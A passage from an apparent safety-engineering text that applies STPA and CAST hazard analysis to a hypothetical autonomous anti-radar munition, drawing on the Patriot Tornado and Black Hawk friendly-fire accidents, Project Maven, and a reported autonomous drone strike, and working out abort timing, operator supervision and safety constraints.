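To make 95% of the nominations right with 10 radars present, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.05%. Requiring two matching observations would cut it to 0.04% if the errors were independent, and 96% of the nominations would then be right. But a truck that looks like a radar at one moment will probably still look like one 10 seconds later. If the second observation always repeats the first mistake, the false alarm rate stays at 2%.

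The munition's figures are invented, but real battles can be at least as lopsided. McCarthy cites a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on the Patriot batteries in the Iraq war of 2003. In 30 days, the batteries successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 60 Patriot units, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a rare error was likely to occur. There were three friendly-fire incidents.

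### When silence counts as evidence

Friend-or-foe equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend because it is hard for an enemy to fake. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since the aircraft's equipment may have lost power or the air-defense battery may not have loaded the right codes.

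The strength of a missing reply as evidence also depends on the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft, which the task force put at 4,000 to 1 in 2003. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply and enemy aircraft never replied, there would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for each silent enemy. Other evidence, such as speed or flight path, would have to rule out 39 of those 40 before a silent aircraft was as likely to be an enemy as a friend.

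The munition's draft design has the same flaw, because it treats any radar missing from the list of friendly positions as the enemy's. Friend-or-foe transmitters would help protect the army's own radars, but not a radar that friendly troops captured an hour ago and have not yet fitted with one.

### The shooting down of ZG710

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado on 22 March 2003 treated silence as evidence in this way. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. McCarthy later analysed the accident with CAST, working from this summary and the task force's report without gathering new evidence. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft, but its crew launched the missile, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

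Besides the missing reply, the computer used an object's flight profile and other characteristics to classify it. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide. The Tornado ZG710 had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and its flight path met them. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the object, got no reply and fired, hitting the aircraft at about 17,900 feet.

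Coalition aircraft were using two friend-or-foe identification modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, which normally came over a data link that the battery lacked. Mode 1 might have identified the Tornado, but not if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole identification system.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not cover false alarms. McCarthy judged that the voice relay through a neighbouring battery would probably have been too slow for them to check with headquarters. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the Board found that they had complied. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified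 the aircraft while following these rules.

Going up the control structure from the aircraft and the battery to the combined headquarters in Qatar, McCarthy asked at each level what people had believed and why nothing corrected them:

| Controller | Belief | What was true | Why the belief survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Their friend-or-foe system was replying | It probably had no power | Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning |
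| Patriot crew | An anti-radiation missile was attacking them | A friendly aircraft was coming in to land | They had no other source of identification |
| Battalion headquarters (possibly) | Friend-or-foe replies were enough to protect friendly aircraft | The battery depended on one mode | It had no data link to the battery |
| RAF air wing | ZG710's system was working, as the ground check had shown | There is no firm evidence that it replied to anyone during the mission | No later check exposed the fault |

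Unlike the landing in Warsaw, this accident probably did involve a broken component, but that failure only kept the Tornado from identifying itself. The rest of the accident resulted from people and software following their instructions. The Tornado's crew flew at the published speeds and heights, the computer applied its criteria, and the Patriot's crew obeyed its rules.

STPA would express the accident as several unsafe control actions. Here "P" stands for Patriot, and the hazards are those on the munition's list:

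| | Unsafe control action | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | The Patriot crew launches a missile when the tracked object is a friendly aircraft [H-1] | The rules allowed self-defence against an object of the displayed class |
| P-2 | The Patriot crew does not stop the engagement when its missile is flying towards a friendly aircraft [H-1] | The crew still believed that the object was a missile |
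| P-3 | The battalion headquarters does not order the battery to narrow its criteria when friendly aircraft are descending within its range [H-1] | The data link was down, and headquarters did not use the voice relay for this |
| P-4 | The battalion headquarters does not supply the Mode 1 codes when the battery is operating near friendly aircraft [H-1] | The codes normally came over the missing link |
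| P-5 | The air operations command prescribes an approach that meets the battery's criteria when the route is within the battery's range [H-1] | The procedures did not take the Patriots' positions into account |

The computer's misclassification has no row because the symbol on the screen was feedback to the crew. It belongs in the loss scenario that explains P-1. "The crew launches too early" has no row either, because launching at a friendly aircraft would have been just as unsafe a minute later. The crew's haste is still part of the cause, since the Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. They had a reason to hurry, because waiting could have killed them if a missile had really been homing in on their radar [H-5].

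The Board made 12 recommendations, of which the ministry published five. The RAF commander who reviewed its report added three more. McCarthy's recommendations cover more of the control structure:

| Problem | Published British recommendations | McCarthy |
|---|---|---|
| No cockpit warning of some power failures | Make every failure trigger the warning | The same |
| Fault not found in flight | Check for a reply after take-off | Also check all modes before take-off, using codes from an independent source, and repeat the check when a new controller takes over the aircraft |
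| Very broad criteria | None | Match the criteria to the threats expected in the area, and send them by other means if the data link is down |
| Isolated battery | None | Review whether a battery may operate without outside identification, and set conditions if it may |
| Crew trusted the classification | None | Train crews to recognise and override a wrong one |
| Approach within range of the Patriots | Coordinate the planning and use of airspace more closely | Also write the approach procedures around the missile units and set up safe corridors |

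The Board listed the broad criteria, the isolation and the crew's training among the contributory factors. The middle column has blanks for these problems because the battery belonged to the US Army, and the Board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

McCarthy's most important recommendation for a classifier, to narrow the criteria, is also the hardest to carry out. Narrower criteria spare more friendly aircraft but may miss an unusual missile, so H-1 becomes less likely and H-5 more likely. McCarthy wants criteria that are neither too broad nor too narrow but gives no method for finding that balance. Finding it requires estimating how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles will be in the area, as in the radar example, and deciding how to rank the two losses.

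### When the class is right but the status has changed

The software can also classify an object correctly and still attack something the law protects. Suppose the crew of an enemy radar truck surrender by radio to advancing troops. They stay in the cabin, as instructed, and leave the radar running. The munition detects the same signal from the same truck, with nobody in the open within 100 metres, and commits. It has correctly classified the truck as an enemy military radar, but the crew became protected persons when they surrendered, so the strike is a case of H-2.

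A newer image would not have helped, because the surrender changed nothing visible to the camera. The software could have received this information only through a message, and the draft design has no message for reporting a surrender. The operator could send an abort if someone told him in time.

Buildings change status too, as the school at Minab did. A classifier trained to recognise military buildings might have labelled the building correctly while it stood inside the Revolutionary Guards compound, then kept the label after it no longer did. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) places the school less than 100 yards from a naval installation that was still there. Given the munition's 100-metre limit, even an accurate strike on the nearest part of the installation during school hours could have been hazardous (H-2).

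### Functional insufficiency

Carmakers face the same difficulty with automated driving. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise while all the car's parts are working, such as braking hard for a shadow or failing to brake for a pedestrian.

ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means the specification is wrong or incomplete for some situation. A performance insufficiency means the sensors or software cannot do what the situation requires. Either kind can stay hidden for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun on a wet road, exposes it.

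For the munition, the analysts could sort the scenarios like this:

| Scenario | Insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| The profile fits a captured radar | Specification | Friendly troops switch the radar on |
| The list of classes has no place for a harvester | Specification | A harvester parks beside a real radar |
| The classifier misreads a truck under snow | Performance, and specification if nobody ruled out snow | Snowfall |
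| The software treats a radar missing from the list as the enemy's | Specification | Headquarters leaves a friendly radar off the list |
| The software does not know that the crew has surrendered | Specification | The crew surrenders by radio |

The sorting helps decide who has to act. More training images may fix the problem with snow, but the software cannot learn from images who owns a radar. For that problem, the army has to decide what the munition may attack and what information it must have before it attacks.

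The standard also divides driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is harder for a weapon because an army may not know where it will fight next, whereas a carmaker can collect data on the roads where it will sell the car. An enemy, unlike a pedestrian, also has good reason to disguise itself or otherwise create triggering conditions on purpose. ISO 21448 does not cover such attacks, so the munition's analysts have to add them to the analysis.

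### Evidence from the field

Few public figures show how well military target recognition works in war, and many of those concern Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. Its computer vision software marks people and vehicles in drone video. People decide on the strikes, but an autonomous weapon would have to do the same recognition with nobody checking the result. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System.

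The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures come from Manson's book by way of The Intercept and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). One would expect low accuracy from a classifier outside its training conditions. But "accuracy" could mean the share of objects the software found or the share of its detections that were right, which are very different measures, as the radar example showed. The models are also years old, and their successors may be much better.

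One strike shows how a correct detection can lead to harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, recounts that the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating a vehicle near the raid as a threat.

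The same article compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures come from Airwars, a British group that tracks reports of civilian harm, and Bot Mutiny gives them as follows:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
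| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The number of strikes does not explain the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of the 64 to just over 30 of the 153. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce such a difference.

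The extra strikes cannot simply be attributed to Maven either. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. In November, a month before Maven's arrival, Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) reported a sharp rise. Amnesty International's figures, as reported in the Mail & Guardian, were 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018.

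The records are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 data, so the data collectors changed partway through the "after" period. That page also gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The lower figure is less than the 104 deaths in the four years of the comparison, presumably because the comparison includes strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child who died in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that a Pentagon inquiry found that those involved in that strike had followed standard procedures. The comparison would count such deaths whether or not Maven had any part in them.

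The Intercept published Shabibi's article under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the order of events, but the data cannot show that Maven caused the rise. Nor do they support the claim by Maven's advocates that it made targeting more accurate and reduced harm. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role across enough strikes is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. If it did, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement.

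## Analysing operators, commanders and the power to abort

The munition's operator and commander can hold beliefs as outdated or mistaken as anything in the software, so the analysts examine both people's commands the same way they examine the software's, while allowing for how people form and change beliefs.

Unlike software, which overwrites a stored value when a new reading arrives, people first try to fit new information into what they already believe, and they find reasons to discount what does not fit. Leveson explains that a belief becomes harder to change the longer someone has held it and the more sources have supported it. People also simplify their procedures over time, so the written rules may not describe what they do. After an accident, their motives are often impossible to establish, and Leveson thinks analysts can only set out the possible explanations.

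### The commands people give

The table continues the munition's list of unsafe control actions. It has no column for duration because none of these commands lasts.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | UCA-17: The operator does not abort when a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact [H-2]<br>UCA-18: The operator does not abort when the munition is diving on an object that is not an enemy military radar [H-1] | UCA-19: The operator aborts when the target is an authorised enemy radar and friendly aircraft are within range of its missiles [H-6] | UCA-20: The operator sends the abort too late to arrive within 15 seconds of commit when a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact [H-2] |
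| Authorise an area | UCA-21: The commander does not authorise an area when an enemy radar there is guiding missiles at friendly aircraft [H-6] | UCA-22: The commander authorises an area when friendly troops there are using a captured radar of a listed type [H-1] | UCA-23: The commander authorises an area too late, after friendly aircraft have come within range of the radar's missiles [H-6] |
| Withdraw authorisation | UCA-24: The commander does not withdraw authorisation when a civil airport in the area has started using a radar of a listed type [H-1] | UCA-25: The commander withdraws authorisation when an enemy radar in the area is guiding missiles at friendly aircraft [H-6] | UCA-26: The commander withdraws authorisation too late for an abort to reach a munition that is diving on the airport's radar [H-1] |
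| Approve more time | UCA-27: The commander does not approve more time when friendly aircraft are still within range of the radar's missiles [H-6] | UCA-28: The commander approves more time when the enemy radars have left and other vehicles remain [H-1] | UCA-29: The commander approves more time too late, after the munition has turned for home, when friendly aircraft are still within range [H-6] |

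UCA-21 and UCA-25 reveal a mistake in the hazard list. H-6 covers only a radar "that the commander has authorised it to attack", so a commander who authorised nothing could never cause it. That wording was harmless while the analysts were examining the software, but it leaves this failure by the commander out of the analysis. They should change the wording to "an enemy radar that it could lawfully attack".

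The table does not include "The commander authorises an area on old intelligence" because the age of the intelligence is a cause. Old intelligence belongs in the loss scenarios for UCA-22, along with the case where the report is recent but nobody has told headquarters about the captured radar.

On a ship, the counterpart of UCA-19 is an operator stopping the defensive gun while a missile is approaching [H-5]. The operator may have mistaken the missile for a friendly aircraft. Operators should stop the gun when they doubt that a target is hostile, but if the target is a missile, stopping could let it sink the ship.

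### Fifteen seconds to stop an attack

An abort works only if it reaches the munition within 15 seconds of commit. In that time, the munition has to tell the operator what it is attacking, the operator has to recognise a problem and decide to stop the attack, and the command has to travel back. If *d* is the delay on the data link in each direction and *t* is the time the operator needs, the veto arrives in time when:

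2*d* + *t* ≤ 15

Suppose the operator needs 8 seconds:

| Seconds after commit | Link delay of 2 seconds | Link delay of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator receives the notice | 2 | 5 |
| The operator sends the abort | 10 | 13 |
| The abort reaches the munition | 12 | 18 |
| Result | Arrives with 3 seconds to spare | Arrives 3 seconds too late |

The longest delay that still leaves enough time is 3.5 seconds each way. On the slower link, the operator has a working abort button and a clear picture, but cannot stop an attack in time even if it looks wrong from the moment of commit. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes supervised weapons, which a person can stop, from fully autonomous ones, which nobody can stop in time. By that definition, the munition becomes fully autonomous when the link slows down, even though nothing on board has changed.

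The 8 seconds are an assumption, and the developer should measure the real figure with operators who are tired, busy and not expecting a fault. The developer shouldn't use the average, because on the faster link an operator who takes 12 seconds is already too late, as is one who has to ask the commander for permission.

A timely veto can save someone whom the software would not. In the earlier scenario, the software ignored the farmer, who was walking towards the radar but was still outside the 100-metre circle. One image showed him at 135 metres, and the next, taken 2 seconds after commit, showed him at 120. An operator who compared the two could see that he was approaching. With a 2-second link, the abort would arrive 14 seconds after commit, just in time.

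That rescue is possible only if the camera takes an image in the first 3 seconds after commit, because a later one leaves too little time. The camera takes one every 10 seconds, so if commits are equally likely at any point in that cycle, only about three attacks in ten will have an image in time. In the others, the operator has to decide from an image taken before commit, or from a newer one that arrives too late to help.

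One operator may also have to watch several munitions. If two commit at the same moment and the operator deals with them in turn, the second abort arrives after 2 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 20 seconds. An army that assigns one operator to six munitions may find that the operator can supervise only one of them if they commit together.

### What the operator needs to see

An operator who sees only the munition's own classification cannot check it independently, even with plenty of time. The screen shows "radar truck, 97%" both for a real radar truck and for a repair truck that the classifier has mistaken for one, and the operator has nothing to compare it with.

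In the earlier example with 10 radars, the classifier nominated 9.5 radars and 20 other vehicles on average, so 32% of its nominations were right. An operator who couldn't tell radars from other vehicles and vetoed half of the nominations would leave 4.75 radars and 10 other vehicles on average, which is still 32%. If the operator instead sees the camera images, stops 16 of the 20 false nominations and mistakenly stops one real radar in ten, 8.55 radars and 4 other vehicles remain, and 68% of the remaining attacks are right.

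The camera image is a better check, but it is not fully independent, because snow that hides a truck's outline can deceive both the classifier and the operator. It also cannot confirm some facts, such as who is using a radar. To recognise a captured radar, the operator needs current positions of friendly units from a source other than the munition's onboard list.

The analysts can test for independence by checking what the operator would see if each thing the software treats as true were false. If the screen would look the same, the operator is not a safeguard against that error, even if the manual lists the operator as one.

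### Who can cancel the attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The article does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, or to whom these facts must be apparent, so the analysts have to determine both for the munition.

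| What changes | Software | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer approaches the radar during the dive | Can abort if its rule covers him and it gets another image in time | Can abort only if an early image shows him and the link is fast | Too far away to act in time |
| The radar's crew surrenders by radio | Cannot find out | Can abort if somebody passes on the news | Can withdraw authorisation before the munition commits |
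| An airport takes over the radar | Cannot find out | Can abort if somebody passes on the news | Can withdraw authorisation if the intelligence staff notice |
| More civilians are present than the commander expected | Can apply a fixed limit | Can judge what the images show, if there is time | Can weigh the harm against the military advantage, but not during the dive |

No single controller can handle all four cases, so the analysts have to assign each kind of change to someone who can learn of it in time to respond and has a command that works. Nobody meets these conditions during the last 5 seconds of the dive.

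The treaty places duties on the parties to a conflict and the people who act for them. If only the software can react in time, people have to meet their duty earlier, when they write the abort rule and decide where to use the munition. The rule then has to include a judgement about how much civilian harm would be excessive, made before anyone knows which radar the munition will find or who will be nearby.

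### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

People can have the authority, the equipment and several minutes to stop an attack and still not do so. When the F-15s shot down the two Black Hawks in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, the weather was clear and, apart from an unexplained problem with the friend-or-foe signals, the equipment worked. Leveson analyses the accident at every level of the control structure, shown here in simplified form:

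```
                    COMBINED TASK FORCE
                     |               |
          AIR FORCE COMPONENT   ARMY COORDINATION CENTER
                     |               |
          MISSION DIRECTOR           |
          (on the ground)            |
                     |               |
          AIRBORNE COMMANDER         |
          (on board the AWACS)       |
                     |               |
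                F-15 PILOTS    BLACK HAWK PILOTS
                     ^               ^
                     |               |
                     AWACS CONTROLLERS
             (tracking, warnings, radio guidance)
```

The Air Force and Army chains of command met only at the top. The Air Force planned its flights in detail, while the Army's helicopter crews often learned their destinations on the day. A joint operations centre received the Army's plans for 14 April the evening before, but it had no procedure for passing them to the Air Force planners. The F-15 pilots' schedule did not list the helicopters, and the briefers had told the pilots that their aircraft would be the first in the zone.

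Inside the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft within it. The rules required the first controller to hand over each aircraft at the border. He normally didn't do this for helicopters, because they usually flew only a short way in, to the Army's base at Zakhu. This shortcut seemed safe until the Black Hawks flew on towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. Their pilots reported the new leg by code names, but the controller did not know which towns these stood for.

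Leveson's account contains several pairs of beliefs that could not both be true:

| Question | One answer | The conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are friendly helicopters in the zone? | The F-15 pilots believed there were none | The Black Hawk pilots knew they were there and thought the AWACS was following them |
| Where are they? | The first AWACS controller thought they were near the border | They were far inside the zone |
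| Who tracks aircraft north of the 36th parallel? | The surveillance officer thought the other controllers did | The other controllers thought the surveillance officer did |
| May helicopters enter before the fighters have searched the zone? | The Air Force's written order said no | The Army's pilots had an official exception |
| Who decides whether to fire? | The airborne commander expected the pilots to ask him | Some pilots thought they could decide if a threat was imminent |

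The lead F-15 pilot twice reported a radar contact. After the first report, the controller for the zone saw nothing there. Three minutes later, he answered the second with "hits there", meaning he had a radar return but did not identify it as friendly. The pilot then flew past one helicopter at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to the side, and identified it as an Iraqi Hind. Test pilots who later repeated the pass could not recognise a Black Hawk or see any of its six American flags.

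His wingman was supposed to confirm the identification. He replied "Tally two", which the leader took as agreement, although the wingman later said he had only meant that he could see two helicopters. He told investigators that he had expected Hinds because the leader had called them Hinds, and that he saw nothing to contradict it. A second pair of eyes was therefore no more independent than an operator reading the software's label. (The wingman later testified that he could identify them as Hinds, and both pilots faced possible criminal charges when they gave their accounts.)

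The commanders had written the rules of engagement to slow such encounters down, and the airborne commander had the authority to stop this one. A week earlier, the officer in that role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an intercept because the Iraqi aircraft was outside the zone. This time, the airborne commander heard the leader's radio calls but didn't intervene, because he expected the pilots to consult him before firing. He testified that he took "engaged" to mean they were going down for a closer look. His inaction corresponds to UCA-18 in the munition's analysis, with an officer in place of the operator.

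The shootdown came seven minutes after the first radar contact. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat to the fighters and were not about to escape. The mission director said that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. There was ample time to veto the attack, but the airborne commander did not know that the time for a veto had begun.

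The AWACS crew also lost their last reminders of the helicopters. When the mountains blocked the radar signal, the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the system removed the arrow after 60 seconds. Designers who make an alert disappear when nobody answers it are assuming that silence means the person has dealt with it. The munition's designers could make the same mistake with a warning on the operator's screen.

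Investigators identified about 130 factors in the accident. The military tried only the senior director, and the court acquitted him. Later changes gave the helicopters compatible radios and required the AWACS to broadcast their positions. Leveson notes that the only change for the airborne commander and the mission director was a clarification of their roles.

### When two controllers share a task

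To explain where such confusion arises, Leveson borrows Jacques Leplat's distinction between overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, and boundary areas, where they control neighbouring processes. In a study of the steel industry that Leplat cites, 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although these areas were a small part of the total.

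Conflicting commands can be as dangerous as missing ones. In 2002, two airliners on a collision course over southern Germany received contradictory instructions from their on-board warning systems and a controller on the ground. Either source alone would have kept them apart, but one crew obeyed the warning system, the other obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided.

The munition's abort is an overlap area, since the software and the operator can both give it. Each may leave it to the other, at least in the sense that the developer writes a lax abort rule because there is an operator, and the operator relaxes because there is an abort rule. Their commands can also undo each other:

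*A radar's crew surrenders by radio, and the operator aborts the attack in time. The munition climbs away and resumes its search. Ten seconds later it observes the same radar, which still fits the target profile, and commits again. By now the operator is dealing with another munition [H-2].*

The software has carried out the abort and followed its specification. The abort command gave no reason for stopping the attack, so the software's assessment of the radar is unchanged. An analyst who examined the two controllers separately would probably find nothing wrong with either.

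A boundary area exists where two brigades operate side by side. Each headquarters lists the friendly radars in its own area. When a radar truck from one brigade crosses into the other's area, the first headquarters may delete it from its list before the second has added it.

In the 2017 thesis *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson argued that STPA gives analysts too little guidance on such problems, and added steps based on four ways in which coordination can be flawed and nine elements that good coordination requires. Johnson applied these steps to unmanned aircraft in shared airspace and to a 2003 Patriot friendly-fire accident, and reports finding scenarios and recommendations that the official analyses lacked. The results are encouraging, but Johnson both invented the extension and carried out the comparison. Analysts could apply a modest version to the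 munition by taking every pair of controllers who share a command or a border and asking what happens if each expects the other to act, or if both act at once.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that people had sent the drone to the gas station but that software had chosen what to hit there. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the evidence came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that the drone struck the wall of a neighbouring building.

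| Reported finding | Inference |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and a group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them |
| The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | The computers made the targeting decisions |
| The memory of one computer held images of the terrain | The drone used them to stay on course |
| The code showed which objects the software had learned to recognise, including propane tanks | The drone was heading for the tanks when it hit the wall |

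The missing antennas rule out an ordinary radio-controlled drone, but they do not show that software chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without antennas could also follow a programmed route. The code is much stronger evidence, because a drone on a fixed route would not need to recognise propane tanks. Even so, the code shows only what the software could do, not what it did in the drone's last few seconds.

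All of this comes from one side in the war, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. The reporters saw two other drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that a photographed module was its product. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Other reports make the claim plausible. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, had already described another Russian drone, the V2U, as selecting targets independently. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May. Bondar told reporters that, if the findings hold, Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of civilians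 dying in a Russian attack of this kind.

Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) said that such attacks leave machines to determine what counts as a legitimate target. In Zaporizhzhia, however, people had made most of that decision when they chose a gas station in a city. A remote pilot aiming at the same tanks might well have killed the same three people, so the strike is weak evidence that autonomy made the outcome worse. The strike also does not look like a classification error, since the software may have detected exactly what its developers had trained it to find.

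The design did remove the power to abort. Without an antenna, the drone could not have received an order to stop if the people who launched it had learned that civilians were at the pumps. Launch was their last control action, and their information about the site grew older until impact. If the Ukrainian findings are right, nobody could have cancelled the attack under Article 57(2)(b) after launch, unless the software had a rule for recognising civilians and turning away. No such rule appears in the published findings.

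### Is a human supervisor worth having?

Scharre argues for supervision because a person who has to approve each attack can notice the first mistake and prevent the next, even if people make no fewer mistakes than software. An autonomous weapon that has started to fail can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may fail in the same way.

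In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) opposes letting machines decide when to fire in close ground combat, although he once made such a decision wrongly himself. In August 2009, he led a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that a soldier has to judge what someone intends. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and in his view software can compare patterns but cannot make that judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

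His story supports the other side almost as well. He had judgement, training and authority, and he still made the wrong decision because everything he was told agreed. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped. It could have helped only if it had information that the people on the ridge lacked or had overlooked, such as the positions of their own troops. Likewise, a human who checks software can help only by having information that the software lacks or has overlooked.

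Speed is the most common objection to relying on a human check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The munition's operator has the same problem when the link is slow. Requiring approval for every shot would solve this for the munition but could leave a ship undefended. The usual compromise on ships is to let the gun fire by itself while an operator watches, which protects the crew but leaves the operator little time to abort if the target is a friendly aircraft.

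Over-reliance is harder to detect than delay. If 98% of the software's nominations are correct, an operator sees 49 correct ones for every false one, and each shift gives him more reason to stop checking. If he accepts them all, he is still right 98% of the time, so his overall accuracy doesn't show whether he is supervising. The share of false nominations he stops, which in this case is zero, does show it.

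Such trust has been found in accidents. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado ZG710 had learned to trust its system, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. But we cannot tell from accidents how common this trust is, because inquiries seldom examine cases in which an operator stopped a bad attack. The F-15 intercept that the airborne commander called off in April 1994 is on record mainly because F-15s shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters a week later.

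Some developers have decided that they do not yet know enough to remove the human operator. A Ukrainian company, DevDroid, makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically but do not fire by themselves. In *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a company representative told the BBC that this was because of concerns about friendly fire, and that the company could enable automatic firing once it had more experience. Because this safeguard is a setting, analysts of such a gun would have to treat "enable automatic firing" as a control action and identify the contexts in which it is unsafe.

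Supervision over a slow link still has some value. Suppose an army launches 20 munitions with the same faulty list of friendly positions, and the operator supervises them over a link with a 5-second delay. The operator cannot stop the first munition from striking a friendly radar if nothing looks wrong until it dives. But an operator who recognises the mistake can recall the other 19 before they commit, provided the screen shows what the first one hit and the commander has authorised a full recall in advance.

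## Writing safety constraints, tests and the findings to flag

The munition's analysts now have 29 unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for many of them. Engineers cannot design directly from a scenario, so the analysts have to turn each scenario into a condition that the weapon or its users must meet, and then write a test for that condition.

### From an unsafe control action to a requirement

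Leveson and Thomas write their constraints by inverting the unsafe control actions. "The software does not abort when a protected person comes within 100 metres of the point of impact after commit" (UCA-6) becomes "The software must abort when a protected person comes within 100 metres of the point of impact after commit". This takes seconds, but the resulting constraint depends on whether a protected person is actually within 100 metres, which the software cannot check.

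*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) gives a small example of the same gap. A control unit must send a door-lock signal if, and only if, it receives pulses from the turning wheels. That rule refers to feedback, so the analysts still have to check it against the safety constraint for the whole system. A vehicle sliding on locked wheels is moving but produces no pulses, so the unit could satisfy the rule and leave the doors unlocked.

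For UCA-6, the analysts therefore write down three things:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The software must abort when a protected person comes within 100 metres of the point of impact after commit |
| Requirement for the software | Abort unless an image taken 7 seconds before impact shows nobody on foot within 111 metres and no vehicle within 205 metres |
| Assumptions | The camera detects everyone outdoors; nobody is indoors within 100 metres; walkers move at 1.5 metres per second at most, and vehicles at 15 |

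Meeting the requirement satisfies the constraint only if the assumptions hold, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately. A fast motorcycle violates the last assumption, and a farmhouse next to the radar violates the second. The designers could fix the farmhouse problem by forbidding a commit near any building on the map, but maps also go out of date.

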